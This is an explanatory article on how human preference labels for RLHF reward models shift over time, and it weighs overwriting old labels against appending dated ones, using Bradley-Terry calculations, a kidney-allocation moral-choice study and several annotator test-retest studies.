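# When human judgments change: overwriting old preference labels or adding new ones

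## How preference labels train a reward model, and how they can be revised

A preference label records which of two outputs for the same prompt a judge, usually a person, preferred. Companies that build chatbots collect many of these labels and use them to train a reward model, a program that scores any output. They then train the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers adopted it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they like better.

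Preference labels become outdated as people change their minds and companies rewrite their guidelines for annotators, who judge the outputs. Whoever maintains the data can then replace the old label, or keep it and add a new one with a date. This choice affects how the reward model later scores outputs, and whether anyone can find out why it scored them as it did.

### From labels to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. They stored each answer in a database as a triple of the two clips and the choice. A viewer could also call the clips equal, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the pair was left out of the database. The triple did not include the date, the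 viewer or the wording of the question.

Labels for language models look much the same. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five- and eight-point scales running from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, which developers commonly reduce to A or B before training. Lambert adds that the chosen answer need not be good, since it only had to be better than the alternative. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt. Every pair in a ranking became a label, so a ranking of nine outputs gives 36 labels. If a contractor changed their mind about one of the nine outputs, up to eight of those labels could reverse.

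The usual route from labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden score, s, and that the chance of a judge choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Lambert points out that adding the same number to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Solving the formula for the gap gives the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of judges who choose A.

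Engineers fit the model by adjusting a neural network to make their labels as probable as they can. The loss for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the judge's actual choice. If the network gives A a 70% chance, a label for A has a loss of 0.36 and a label for B has a loss of 1.20. When several labels concern the same pair, the total loss is lowest where the predicted probability of A equals the observed share of labels for A, which puts the reward gap between A and B at ln(labels for A / labels for B). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this method as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions that the formula does not turn human values into single numbers.

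The training loss does not depend on when a label was made, so a label from three years ago affects the score as much as one from this morning, and two opposite labels on the same pair cancel. This matters most where each pair has a single label, which is common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports that the major public preference datasets either use one annotator per item or merge several answers into one. A single label for A would, by itself, push the gap between the scores for A and B towards infinity. The gap stays finite because the network must score thousands of other prompts with the same parameters, and because engineers usually make only one pass through the data. If the same person labels the pair again three years later and chooses B, the best gap for that pair, taken alone, becomes zero, as if she could not decide, even if she has firmly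 changed her mind.

### Why a new judgment may not match the old label

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that preference labels are judgments people make under particular instructions and in a cultural context, often with little time and sometimes about an ambiguous question. Any of these conditions can change between labeling rounds. When a new label disagrees with an old one, what that implies about the old label depends on which condition changed.

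Some old labels never recorded a judgment, because the annotator hit the wrong button or misread the task. Xu and colleagues distinguish such errors from legitimate variation between people. A correction should replace a recording error in the training data, but not every mismatch between labels is an error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators had judged each pair. They found opposed preferences in more than 30% of examples. When they read samples of these by hand, they traced most of the disagreement to matters such as the length of an answer or a vague prompt, and comparatively little to annotators' mistakes.

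Labels can also differ because of random variation. Suppose a person would pick A seven times out of ten, on any day of any year. If the person is asked twice, the two answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, so 42% of such labels would look revised although the preference had not changed. The old label is then as good as the new one, and replacing it discards half the evidence. The formula can also allow for slips. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, reasoning that people make errors at some constant rate however lopsided the choice. Under that assumption, a 70% share for A implies a gap of 0.96 instead of 0.85, with no change to the stored labels.

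It is less clear how much of this variation is random. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators contradict themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. It also lists fatigue and question order among the things that shift answers over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats the annotator's state during the work as a source of variation separate from lasting differences between annotators. A label from the end of a long shift may deserve less trust than one from the beginning, even if it is newer.

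Sometimes there may be no preference to record. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 44 cases from a public dataset, PRISM, in which the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator had scored "Hello" and its friendly reply 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes (answers with no opinion behind them), 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as measurement failures, and one as a real but unsettled preference. They acknowledge that this sorting takes judgment, and they chose the cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions do not apply to labels in general. They advise excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, which would apply to the new label as much as to the old.

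When a person really changes their mind, the old label was true when they gave it but no longer predicts what they would choose. It should stop counting as evidence of their present preferences, though it is still good evidence of their past ones. A change of this kind across many people is called preference drift. Drift cannot be distinguished from random variation using one old label and one new one, since either could make the two differ. Asking again later helps, because someone who has settled on B should choose B again next month. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore count stability over time among the marks of a genuine preference.

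The labeling instructions may also have changed while the annotator's judgment stayed the same. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) draws on a Bloomberg workshop with more than 30 experienced project managers. It divides changes to an annotation guideline into updates, which clarify it and leave earlier labels valid, and modifications, which alter or contradict it and so put earlier labels in doubt. It recommends giving both an effective date so that a team can work out which labels it may have to redo. The InstructGPT project shows how large a modification can be. Its contractors put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. The instructions also evolved along the way. A label from the training phase may be sound under the instructions of the time,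 so it would be wrong to call it an error, but it would also be a mistake to train on it as though it followed the new instructions.

Finally, labels may change because different people are giving them. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on 2,885 MultiPref items where each pool agreed internally. The two pools gave different majority labels on 23.6% of the items and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha treats 9.2% as a floor because unanimous items tend to be easier. The ranking of the six models was the same with either pool, so a change of workforce can reverse about one label in eleven without changing a leaderboard. Reward models should be more affected because they learn from individual labels, though Jha offers this as a conjecture and tested only language models acting as judges. If a company hired experts to redo its crowd labels, it would see something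 much like drift even if nobody had changed their mind, and the old labels would still be accurate for the crowdworkers.

Whether anyone may overrule an old preference label depends on the role the annotators had. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply independent evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority as a representative sample of the public. In Coyne's view, designers have no reason not to overrule annotators in the first role when they disagree with them. Coyne is writing about how to design labeling projects, but the distinction also applies to relabeling. Labels that serve as evidence keep their weight until something discredits them, and a company changing its mind doesn't discredit them. If a representative panel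 decided the matter, a later panel might reasonably supersede its decision, much as a new parliament can repeal a law, but the earlier vote would still belong in the record.

### Storage and training

Overwriting means replacing an old label with a new one, which some writers call retroactive relabeling. Appending means adding a new dated label and leaving the old one in place. *Event Sourcing* (2005), an essay on program design, describes a general form of appending in which a system stores every change as a sequence of events, so its operators can reconstruct any past state. A team that overwrites labels can still take snapshots, which are frozen, identifiable copies of the dataset as it stood when engineers trained a given model. But the team can recover only the states it saved, so if a label changes twice between two snapshots, its middle value is lost.

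The storage rule determines which labels a team keeps. The training rule is a separate decision that determines which of the stored labels a model learns from, and with what weight. An append-only store allows almost any training rule. Engineers can use the latest label for each item, pool all the labels, or discount labels by age. If they use only the latest labels, they train on the same data that overwriting would have left them. But if a team overwrites old labels, no training rule can recover them.

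Zhang and colleagues measured how much the training rule can matter by itself. They trained two Bradley-Terry reward models on the same MultiPref judgments, one on the majority label for each pair and one on every annotator's label separately. On held-out pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave the chosen answer an average probability of 0.79, and the model trained on all labels gave it 0.67. The comparison was possible only because the datasets' creators still had the individual labels, which the public releases had merged. Zhang and colleagues later published the separate labels with the creators' help.

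Appending makes more work for whoever writes the training code. Unlike an overwritten dataset, which is ready to use, an appended one contains known errors and superseded labels next to current ones. An engineer who loads the whole file without filtering it will train on all of them together.

### Seventy to thirty, and back

Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers, and 70 favour A. Three years later the same people compare them again, and 30 favour A. The first round gives a score gap of ln(70/30), or about +0.85 in A's favour. If the team overwrites the old labels with the new ones, the gap becomes ln(30/70), or about −0.85. If it keeps the old labels and pools both rounds, each answer has 100 labels in its favour and the gap is zero, which describes the two rounds fairly only if people were undecided throughout.

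 In fact a clear majority had a view on both occasions, and the pooled score matches neither.

Relabeling is expensive, so teams often redo only some of the labels. Suppose this team asks a random 20 people again and overwrites their labels. The 80 labels it keeps include, on average, 56 for A, and the 20 new ones include six. The total is then 62 for A and 38 for B, which gives a reward gap of +0.49.

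| What the team does | Labels for A | Labels for B | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round only | 70 | 30 | +0.85 |
| Re-asks all 100, overwrites | 30 | 70 | −0.85 |
| Re-asks all 100, appends, trains on the latest labels | 30 | 70 | −0.85 |
| Re-asks all 100, appends, pools both rounds | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Re-asks 20, overwrites | 62 | 38 | +0.49 |
| Re-asks 20, appends, pools everything | 76 | 44 | +0.55 |
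| Re-asks 20, appends, trains on the new 20 only | 6 | 14 | −0.85 |

The partly relabeled file matches neither the first year's answers nor the last year's, and without dates nobody can tell this from the file. It looks like a survey of 100 people in which 62 favour A. With a shift of this size, the model keeps scoring A higher until the team has redone half the labels. Appending the same 20 answers and pooling everything is slightly worse, with a score difference of +0.55. But appending also lets the team analyse the new answers alone, which gives an estimate of −0.85. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.49 against 0.22 for a full hundred, but it is good enough to suggest that the other 80 are worth re-asking.

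Totals also don't show how many people changed their answers. For support for A to fall from 70 to 30, at least 40 people must have switched from A to B, but all 100 could have switched, 70 in one direction and 30 in the other. Test-retest agreement, the share of people who give the same answer on both occasions, could therefore be anywhere from 60% down to zero. Agreement near 60% suggests that the group moved steadily in one direction. Lower agreement suggests that people's answers are unstable, and a third round might come out differently again. A team can count the switches only if it still has both answers from each person, either because it never overwrote the first round or because it took a snapshot first.

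## The same moral choices asked again: the kidney allocation study

To find out how often people change their answers, researchers have to ask the same question several times and keep every reply. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this with the hard moral question of which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Software already helps match kidneys to patients, and other researchers have proposed aligning it with the public's moral preferences. The choices have the same form as preference labels, with two patients in place of two chatbot answers.

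The design follows a 2024 study by Boerstler and colleagues, which had participant pools of fewer than 50. They found that individuals contradict themselves more often where people disagree more with one another. Keswani and colleagues saw a similar pattern with many more participants, and also measured how the contradictions affect a trained model.

### Sixty comparisons a session

Each comparison described two invented patients by eight features: number of child dependents, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the operation, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance of rejecting the organ. Participants judged 60 comparisons per session, in up to five sessions of about 22 minutes, an average of 45 hours apart. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, so participants answered each of them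 6 times if they completed three sessions and 10 times if they completed all five. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients every time so that people would not recognise repeated pairs. They drew nearly all the other comparisons at random.

The six repeated pairs came in three levels of difficulty. In the easiest pairs, one feature favours one patient and the remaining seven favour the other. In the middle level, two features favour each patient and the remaining four are equal. The hardest pairs split the features four against four. In one of these, patient A has waited longer, would work more hours, has no violent crimes and has a normal weight. Patient B has four dependents to A's two, would gain 15 years of life rather than 10, does not drink, and is slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

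Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 of those who completed at least three valid sessions, only 132 of whom completed all five. People who come back three times may be more conscientious than those who don't, in which case the results understate how inconsistent ordinary annotators are. The participants were also lay people deciding about hypothetical patients, and doctors with real patients might behave differently.

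### Two kinds of stability

Response stability measures how consistently one person answers one repeated scenario. The researchers find the patient that the person chose at least half the time, which they call the dominant response, and divide the number of times the person chose that patient by the number of times they saw the scenario. Eight answers for A and two for B give a response stability of 0.8. The lowest possible value is 0.5 and the highest is 1. (The paper's prose describes the measure as the share of answers that deviate from the dominant response, but its formula and its range are for the share that match.)

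Someone who answered by tossing a coin would usually score above 0.5, because the dominant response is whichever side came up more often. The average score would be 0.66 with six answers and 0.62 with ten. The order of the answers doesn't affect the score. A person who chose A five times and then B five times scores 0.5, and so does a person who alternated between them, though only the first looks like someone who changed their mind.

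Model stability concerns the way a person weighs the features, including in pairs they never saw. For each person and each session, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the 60 answers, which gives a small model of how that person was choosing that day. They then had the models from two different sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons and recorded how often the predictions agreed. Two unrelated models would agree on some pairs by luck, so the researchers corrected for chance:

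model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.7. A value of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so two models of a person who had not changed would still differ somewhat. This makes it hard to tell how much of any one score reflects real change. But the estimation error should be about as large for sessions two days apart as for sessions eight days apart, so a fall in agreement as the gap widens is better evidence that people are changing.

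### How often the answers changed

Participants departed from their dominant response between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often on pairs with more tradeoffs. If a team asked each question twice, a larger share of labels would reverse. With random departures 20% of the time, about 32% would reverse, so a team that relabeled its hardest items a week later might see about three in ten labels change without any preference drift.

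Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes were not just random noise, because they followed a pattern. People were less stable on scenarios where their own fitted weights scored the two options almost equally, and less stable if their choices drew on more features. Instability was also associated, more weakly, with taking longer to answer. The first finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because under the Bradley-Terry formula people with fixed preferences also waver more when two scores are close.

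Model stability also declined with time: models fitted to different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was small (−0.12) but statistically significant. This decline is harder to explain by random variation alone, which should not depend on the time between sessions.

### Four groups of participants

The researchers split the participants into four groups at the median of each measure. They then used the entropy of the feature weights to gauge how many features each group relied on. Entropy is zero when one feature has all the weight and about 2.08 when all eight are weighted equally.

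| Group | People | Features used over the sessions | Mechanism the researchers propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | Few at first, then fewer | Growing reliance on the most important feature |
| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | More at first, then fewer | Growing reliance on the most important feature |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | Many throughout | Little change in preferences, with complex choices making answers waver |
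| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | The most, throughout | Large shifts in the weight of each feature, or random answering |

Because each measure is split at its median, about half the participants count as unstable on it, however steady participants are as a whole. The two measures are correlated (0.65), so the first and last groups are much larger than the middle two. Some of this correlation is expected because erratic answers also produce erratic models.

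The evidence about the 153 people in the last group is the most ambiguous. Their feature weights moved a great deal, and the total movement correlated with the session number at 0.74. But some positive correlation was inevitable, because the researchers calculated the total by adding up squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only grow. Response times may be more informative, since this group answered faster than the 55 people with unstable answers and stable models, despite using more features. Keswani and colleagues suggest that its members may have treated each scenario separately, without trying to be consistent, or answered more randomly.

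### What instability does to a trained model

Keswani and colleagues next trained a neural network for each participant to predict that person's choices. They used the Bradley-Terry formula, trained each network on 80% of the person's answers, and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 0.16 higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Networks trained as ordinary classifiers gave similar results.

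Better training could not have removed all of this gap. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time at random, even a perfect model of their preferences will mispredict 20% of their answers. Neither overwriting old labels nor appending new ones changes this limit, because neither makes the person's answers more predictable.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. This is closer to how companies train reward models, which usually use data from many people. The gap in error between the most and least stable groups was 0.05, much smaller than with the individual models, but the error rate was higher for every group. In the published version of the paper, Keswani and colleagues report being surprised that GPT-2's error was 0.03 higher for the most stable group than for the two mixed groups. They attribute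 this to training on the whole population. A pooled model can repeatedly mispredict a very consistent person if that person consistently differs from everyone else. For a company with thousands of annotators, differences between people may therefore be a bigger problem than changes in each person's own judgments.

The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry network on one session and tested it on later sessions to see whether its predictions became less accurate over time. For the group that was unstable on both measures, error rose significantly with the number of comparisons since training in three of four tests. In the fourth, with models trained on session 2, the rise was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The increases were small. If the regression in the extended version of the paper used natural logarithms, each doubling of the number of comparisons since session 1 added about 0.8 percentage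 points to this group's error. The estimated starting difference between this group and the most stable one was about 10 points.

The five sessions took a little over eight days on average, so these figures don't show how much judgments would change over the years that a company keeps a dataset. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods but have no data on them. Their results are more useful as a baseline. If a company redoes its labels after three years and finds that 15% have reversed, it should first ask how many would have reversed within a week.

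### Fatigue or reflection

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average, or none of these when someone's moral preferences change. Their answer depends on why the preferences changed. They call a change legitimate if it comes from reflection or from adopting new values, and think a model should follow it. They consider changes caused by tiredness, wandering attention or cognitive bias arbitrary, and think a model should ignore them.

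Both kinds of change can produce the same choices. For example, the 196 people with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and saved effort by looking only at the feature they cared about most, in which case a model should be trained on their early answers. Or they may have worked out what they thought by making the choices, in which case it should be trained on their later answers, which express a settled view.

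People with unstable answers present a similar problem. Some may not have formed a preference yet, so it makes sense to keep asking them. Others may think through every case afresh because so much is at stake. For this second group, Keswani and colleagues suggest aligning the system with their current preferences and showing them where they have contradicted themselves.

Researchers can't tell from the choices alone why people changed their answers, even with ten answers to the same question. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well. Otherwise, a developer can dismiss new answers they dislike as fatigue and accept the ones they like as reflection.

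Earlier interviews suggest what recording people's reasons would add. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, talked to 20 members of the public about kidney allocation. While explaining their views, four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One first said that working hours should not count, then began to treat them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. Data on choices alone would show this only as a change in one weight.

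Two other interviewees simplified their decisions for different reasons. One treated a patient with one dependent the same as a patient with two, reasoning that a child's loss of a parent is enormous suffering either way. The other could not decide between two patients and chose by the years of life gained, "in a spot of indecisiveness". An analyst who had only their choices would see two people using less information, and could not tell that the first was applying a principle while the second was trying to resolve their indecision.

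But people's accounts of themselves are not fully reliable. In the survey, participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with stable answers showed the largest differences between these ratings and the weights inferred from their choices. They tended to say that more features mattered than their choices suggested. They may have stopped acting on considerations they still believed in, which would fit fatigue. They may also have been poor judges of how they decide.

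Asking a third time is another way to test whether reversals are real changes of mind. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) did this with six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. Between the first two rounds, six to eight days apart, participants crossed from one side of the scale to the other in 14% of cases on average. A participant who had reversed their judgment of a dilemma had about five times higher odds of reversing it in the third round than one who hadn't, whereas judgments changed for good reasons should mostly have lasted. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for only 19% of the first round of reversals, though Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people often misreport their own reasoning. Over a week or two, then, most reversals look more like wavering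 than like changes of mind. A team that overwrote labels after the second round would have replaced many judgments that people were about to return to.

Sometimes neither answer should replace the other. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that when people feel torn between two strong priorities, or don't care about either option, a forced choice can make them answer arbitrarily. They propose letting people say they are undecided, which in their simulations considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn someone's preferences. Recording indecision would also help with relabeling, because a team that knew an annotator had been torn would have less reason to treat a different answer later as a correction.

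*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) cites research showing that people often judge differently once they have reflected, learned more or lived with the results. This is a general reason to prefer later judgments, and a good one when someone has since acted on the advice they are judging. It applies less to the kidney study, where the choices were hypothetical and participants learned nothing new about the patients between sessions.

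### What overwriting and appending would do for each group

Overwriting old labels whenever a new one arrived for the same pair would have replaced the labels of only six pairs in this data. The other comparisons, more than 40 in each session, were almost all new, so no later answer would replace the earlier ones. Labels from session 1 would stay in the file beside labels from session 5, even if the person had come to weigh the features differently. To remove the labels that reflect the old weighting, a team would have to discard whole sessions, which for someone who completed all five means keeping 60 of 300 answers.

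For the 147 people who were stable on both measures, overwriting labels or adding new ones makes little difference to the repeated pairs, because the old and new labels usually match. Keeping only the last session would discard four-fifths of the evidence and leave the answers in which people relied on the fewest features. If they relied on fewer features because of fatigue, those are the worst answers to keep. If the team keeps the old labels and adds the new ones, it can train one model on the first session and another on the last, and see whether the difference matters for its purposes.

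Overwriting helps least with the 49 people with stable answers but unstable models. Each new label on a repeated pair would usually match the one it replaced, so the team might conclude that nothing had changed. These people changed how they judged the other comparisons, and the team could find that change only by separating the answers by session, which requires a date or session number on every label.

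Pooling old and new labels works best for the 55 people with unstable answers and stable models, because overwriting only discards information about their preferences. Suppose one of them prefers A and chooses it 80% of the time. The latest answer will be B one time in five, but a majority of ten answers will favour B less than 1% of the time and tie less than 3% of the time. The full set of answers also shows how close the decision was. A split of eight to two implies a score gap of 1.39, while a single label for A gives no sign that the person ever hesitated.

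Pooling is riskier for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, because some of them may have changed their minds. For example, two participants could each judge the same pair twice in each of five sessions, the first answering AA, AA, AB, BB, BB and the second AB, AB, BA, AB, AB. Both would have a response stability of 0.5, and pooling would give both a score gap of zero. If the team had overwritten each answer with the next, it would have a single B for each person. Only the dated sequence shows that the first person moved from A to B and stayed there, while the second gave both answers in every session. The team could then train on the first person's recent answers and treat the second as undecided.

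Keswani and colleagues note that methods which give newer choices more weight suit legitimate changes, and methods that tolerate noisy labels suit random ones, but that choosing between them requires knowing which kind of change has occurred. They have published their data, so other researchers can still look for sequences like these among the 153.

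## Rating the same answers, images and texts a second time

The participants in the kidney study judged invented patients over about a week. Other researchers have asked people to repeat their judgments of chatbot answers, images and short texts, which are closer to what annotators label for reward models. These studies are mostly smaller, but some cover months.

### Agreement after days, weeks and months

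For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A language model wrote one answer using notes about the person's life and tastes, and the other without them. Ten people came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first rated one answer "much better" (73.9%), but in only 17 of the 29 where they had rated it "slightly better" (58.6%).

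Because of this difference, the researchers built their reward model from only the strong preferences, 291 of the 673 labels. The repeated judgments are weak evidence for discarding so many. The two rates differ by 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, so the difference may be due to chance. The Bradley-Terry formula also predicts that slight preferences will be repeated less often, and these labels still help the model learn that the two scores are close.

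Some public datasets contain repeat ratings by accident. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The 44 identical exchanges described earlier come from these 136. The researchers classed only one case as a genuine preference, though an unsettled one. In that case, an annotator gave scores of 63 and 85 to a chatbot's agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person. The scheme had no category for people who had changed their minds, but a firm change would have belonged under genuine preferences, and the researchers found none. A more typical case was a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

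*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) tested whether people label hate speech the same way twice. *Consistency is Key* (2023), a broader study that Abercrombie and Hovy also worked on, had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items in each of four tasks and repeat the work two weeks later. Their labels matched 74.2% of the time, which the researchers call remarkably similar to the earlier result for hate speech. Xu and Jurgens cite this finding when they say annotators contradict themselves about a quarter of the time. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary items. Labels were not reliably more stable on tasks with a supposedly objective answer. People matched their earlier labels 72.6% of the time when deciding whether one sentence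 follows from another, and 74.4% when deciding whether a message is offensive.

Few annotation projects report how often annotators agree with themselves when they label the same item twice. The same researchers searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that did. In most of those, annotators repeated the items within a single session.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) covers a longer gap of six months. Representatives of three disability organisations rated AI-generated images of their communities from 1 to 5, and one of them later rated some of the images again. The two sets of scores had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.54. This measure corrects agreement for chance and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.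 Most of the rater's changes were by one point. Models that the researchers trained to imitate the representatives reached only 0.24 to 0.46 on new images, and some of that shortfall may come from inconsistency in the ratings.

In three more studies, annotators returned after a gap. For *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence in invented dialogues before and after a larger labeling job. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators scored texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective), and two of them scored some texts again. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story, and did the whole task three times.

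| Study | Material repeated | People | Interval | Agreement with their earlier selves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 75 pairs of chatbot answers | 10 | 3 days | 68% |
| *Consistency is Key* | 200 short texts | 16 | 2 weeks | 74.2% |
| Markiewicz and colleagues | 30 dialogues each | 25 | About 2 to 4 weeks | Alpha 0.44 |
| Shvets | 3 myths | 1 | 5 weeks to 10 months | Kappa 0.17–0.29 for labels, 0.47–0.73 for boundaries |
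| Gailit and colleagues | 250 texts, mostly disputed | 2 | 4 months | Correlations of 0.58 and 0.42 |
| *Measuring Preferred Representation* | Some of the AI-generated images | 1 | 6 months | Weighted kappa 0.54 |

Alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance, so both usually come out lower than a raw percentage, and a correlation is a different kind of measure. Because the table mixes these measures, it can't show whether agreement falls as the months pass. To test that, researchers must have people repeat the same task at several intervals. *Consistency is Key* cites two studies that did so, one with gaps of a week to a month and the other with gaps of minutes to days. In both, people became less consistent as the gap grew, as they did in the kidney study.

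### What random variation does to each storage rule

Some choices would differ the second time even if nobody's preferences changed, as with the person in the earlier example who picked A seven times out of ten. If p is the chance that a person makes their usual choice each time, two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 68% therefore implies that p is 0.8, because 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. This is only approximate for the chatbot answers, because participants could also call two answers "about the same", and some of the 24 mismatches may have been switches to a tie. With 75 comparisons, p could plausibly be between about 0.69 and 0.88.

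Suppose a team has 1,000 labels of this quality, asks every question again and overwrites the old answers. About 320 labels will change, 160 from the usual answer to the unusual one and 160 the other way. The new file will have 800 usual answers, as many as the old one. The team has paid for 1,000 judgments and gained nothing, though the changed labels might look like corrections.

If the team keeps both answers, it can see where they match. In 640 of the 680 matching cases, or 94%, both are the person's usual answer. In the other 320 cases the answers differ, and a third answer decides the majority. The majority of three is the usual answer with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 90%. The team doesn't need a third answer where the first two match, since it couldn't change the majority. It can therefore raise reliability from 80% to about 90% with 2,320 judgments instead of 3,000.

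Inconsistency also limits how accurate a reward model can appear, as it did for the models in the kidney study. With 73.9% agreement on strong preferences, even a perfect model would match only about 85% of single labels. The reward model in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study matched 72.8%, which is close to how well participants' own answers predicted their answers three days later.

Majority voting helps only if people have a usual answer. The same 68% would result if participants had fixed preferences on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the other 64%. A third answer would then add nothing, because the majority of three coin tosses is still a coin toss. Even with three answers per pair, the team couldn't distinguish this case from one where p is 0.8 throughout, since both would produce unanimous answers 52% of the time. With four answers it could begin to tell them apart, because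 answers would split evenly on 15% of pairs if p were 0.8 throughout, and on 24% if participants tossed a coin for 64% of the pairs.

The formula also assumes that each answer is independent of the one before. Someone who gives both answers in the same session may remember the first and repeat it. Memory mattered less in the Estonian study, where the annotators recognised some texts after four months but couldn't recall their scores. An annotator's mood or fatigue can also affect all their answers from one sitting in the same way, and taking the majority then doesn't remove the error.

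A consistent bias raises agreement without improving the labels. When Gailit and colleagues had GPT-5 score all 1,000 of their texts three times, the scores correlated at about 0.98. But GPT-5 treated quoted opinions in news stories as a sign of subjectivity, while people mostly ignored them.

Less consistent annotators can also give systematically higher or lower ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts as less harmful than the more consistent half did, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A ceiling effect may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to contradict themselves.

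Majority voting is worst when people really have changed their minds. Suppose someone answers twice, comes to prefer the other option, and then answers a third time, with p still at 0.8. The majority of the three answers matches their present preference only about 30% of the time, because two of the three were given before the preference changed. The latest answer alone matches it 80% of the time. A team that has kept all three answers with their dates can use either rule.

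The team can decide which rule fits by comparing how often annotators agree with their own earlier answers and how often they agree with each other. *Consistency is Key* proposes that if annotators contradict their earlier answers but still agree with each other, the cause is either a systematic error or a change in values across the group. Random variation would reduce both kinds of agreement. After two weeks, 9% of items showed contradiction of earlier answers but agreement between annotators. The researchers could not confirm that their categories match the real causes, partly because two experts who read the items often disagreed about which were ambiguous and which were matters of opinion.

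### Annotators who learn or tire

If annotators get better at the work between rounds, their new labels deserve more weight than their old ones. Markiewicz and colleagues looked for this improvement by having each person label 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again from scratch. Annotators chose from 20 techniques and kept 65% of their original choices on average. They kept "flattery" about 75% of the time but "liking" only 41%. Many changes were to a more specific label, such as from "gratitude" to "give to take". Annotators also worked faster the second time, at 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, and felt more certain. But they reported a workload about a fifth heavier and rated their own performance lower. The researchers interpreted these ratings as learners becoming aware of their mistakes, though tired people might give the same ratings.

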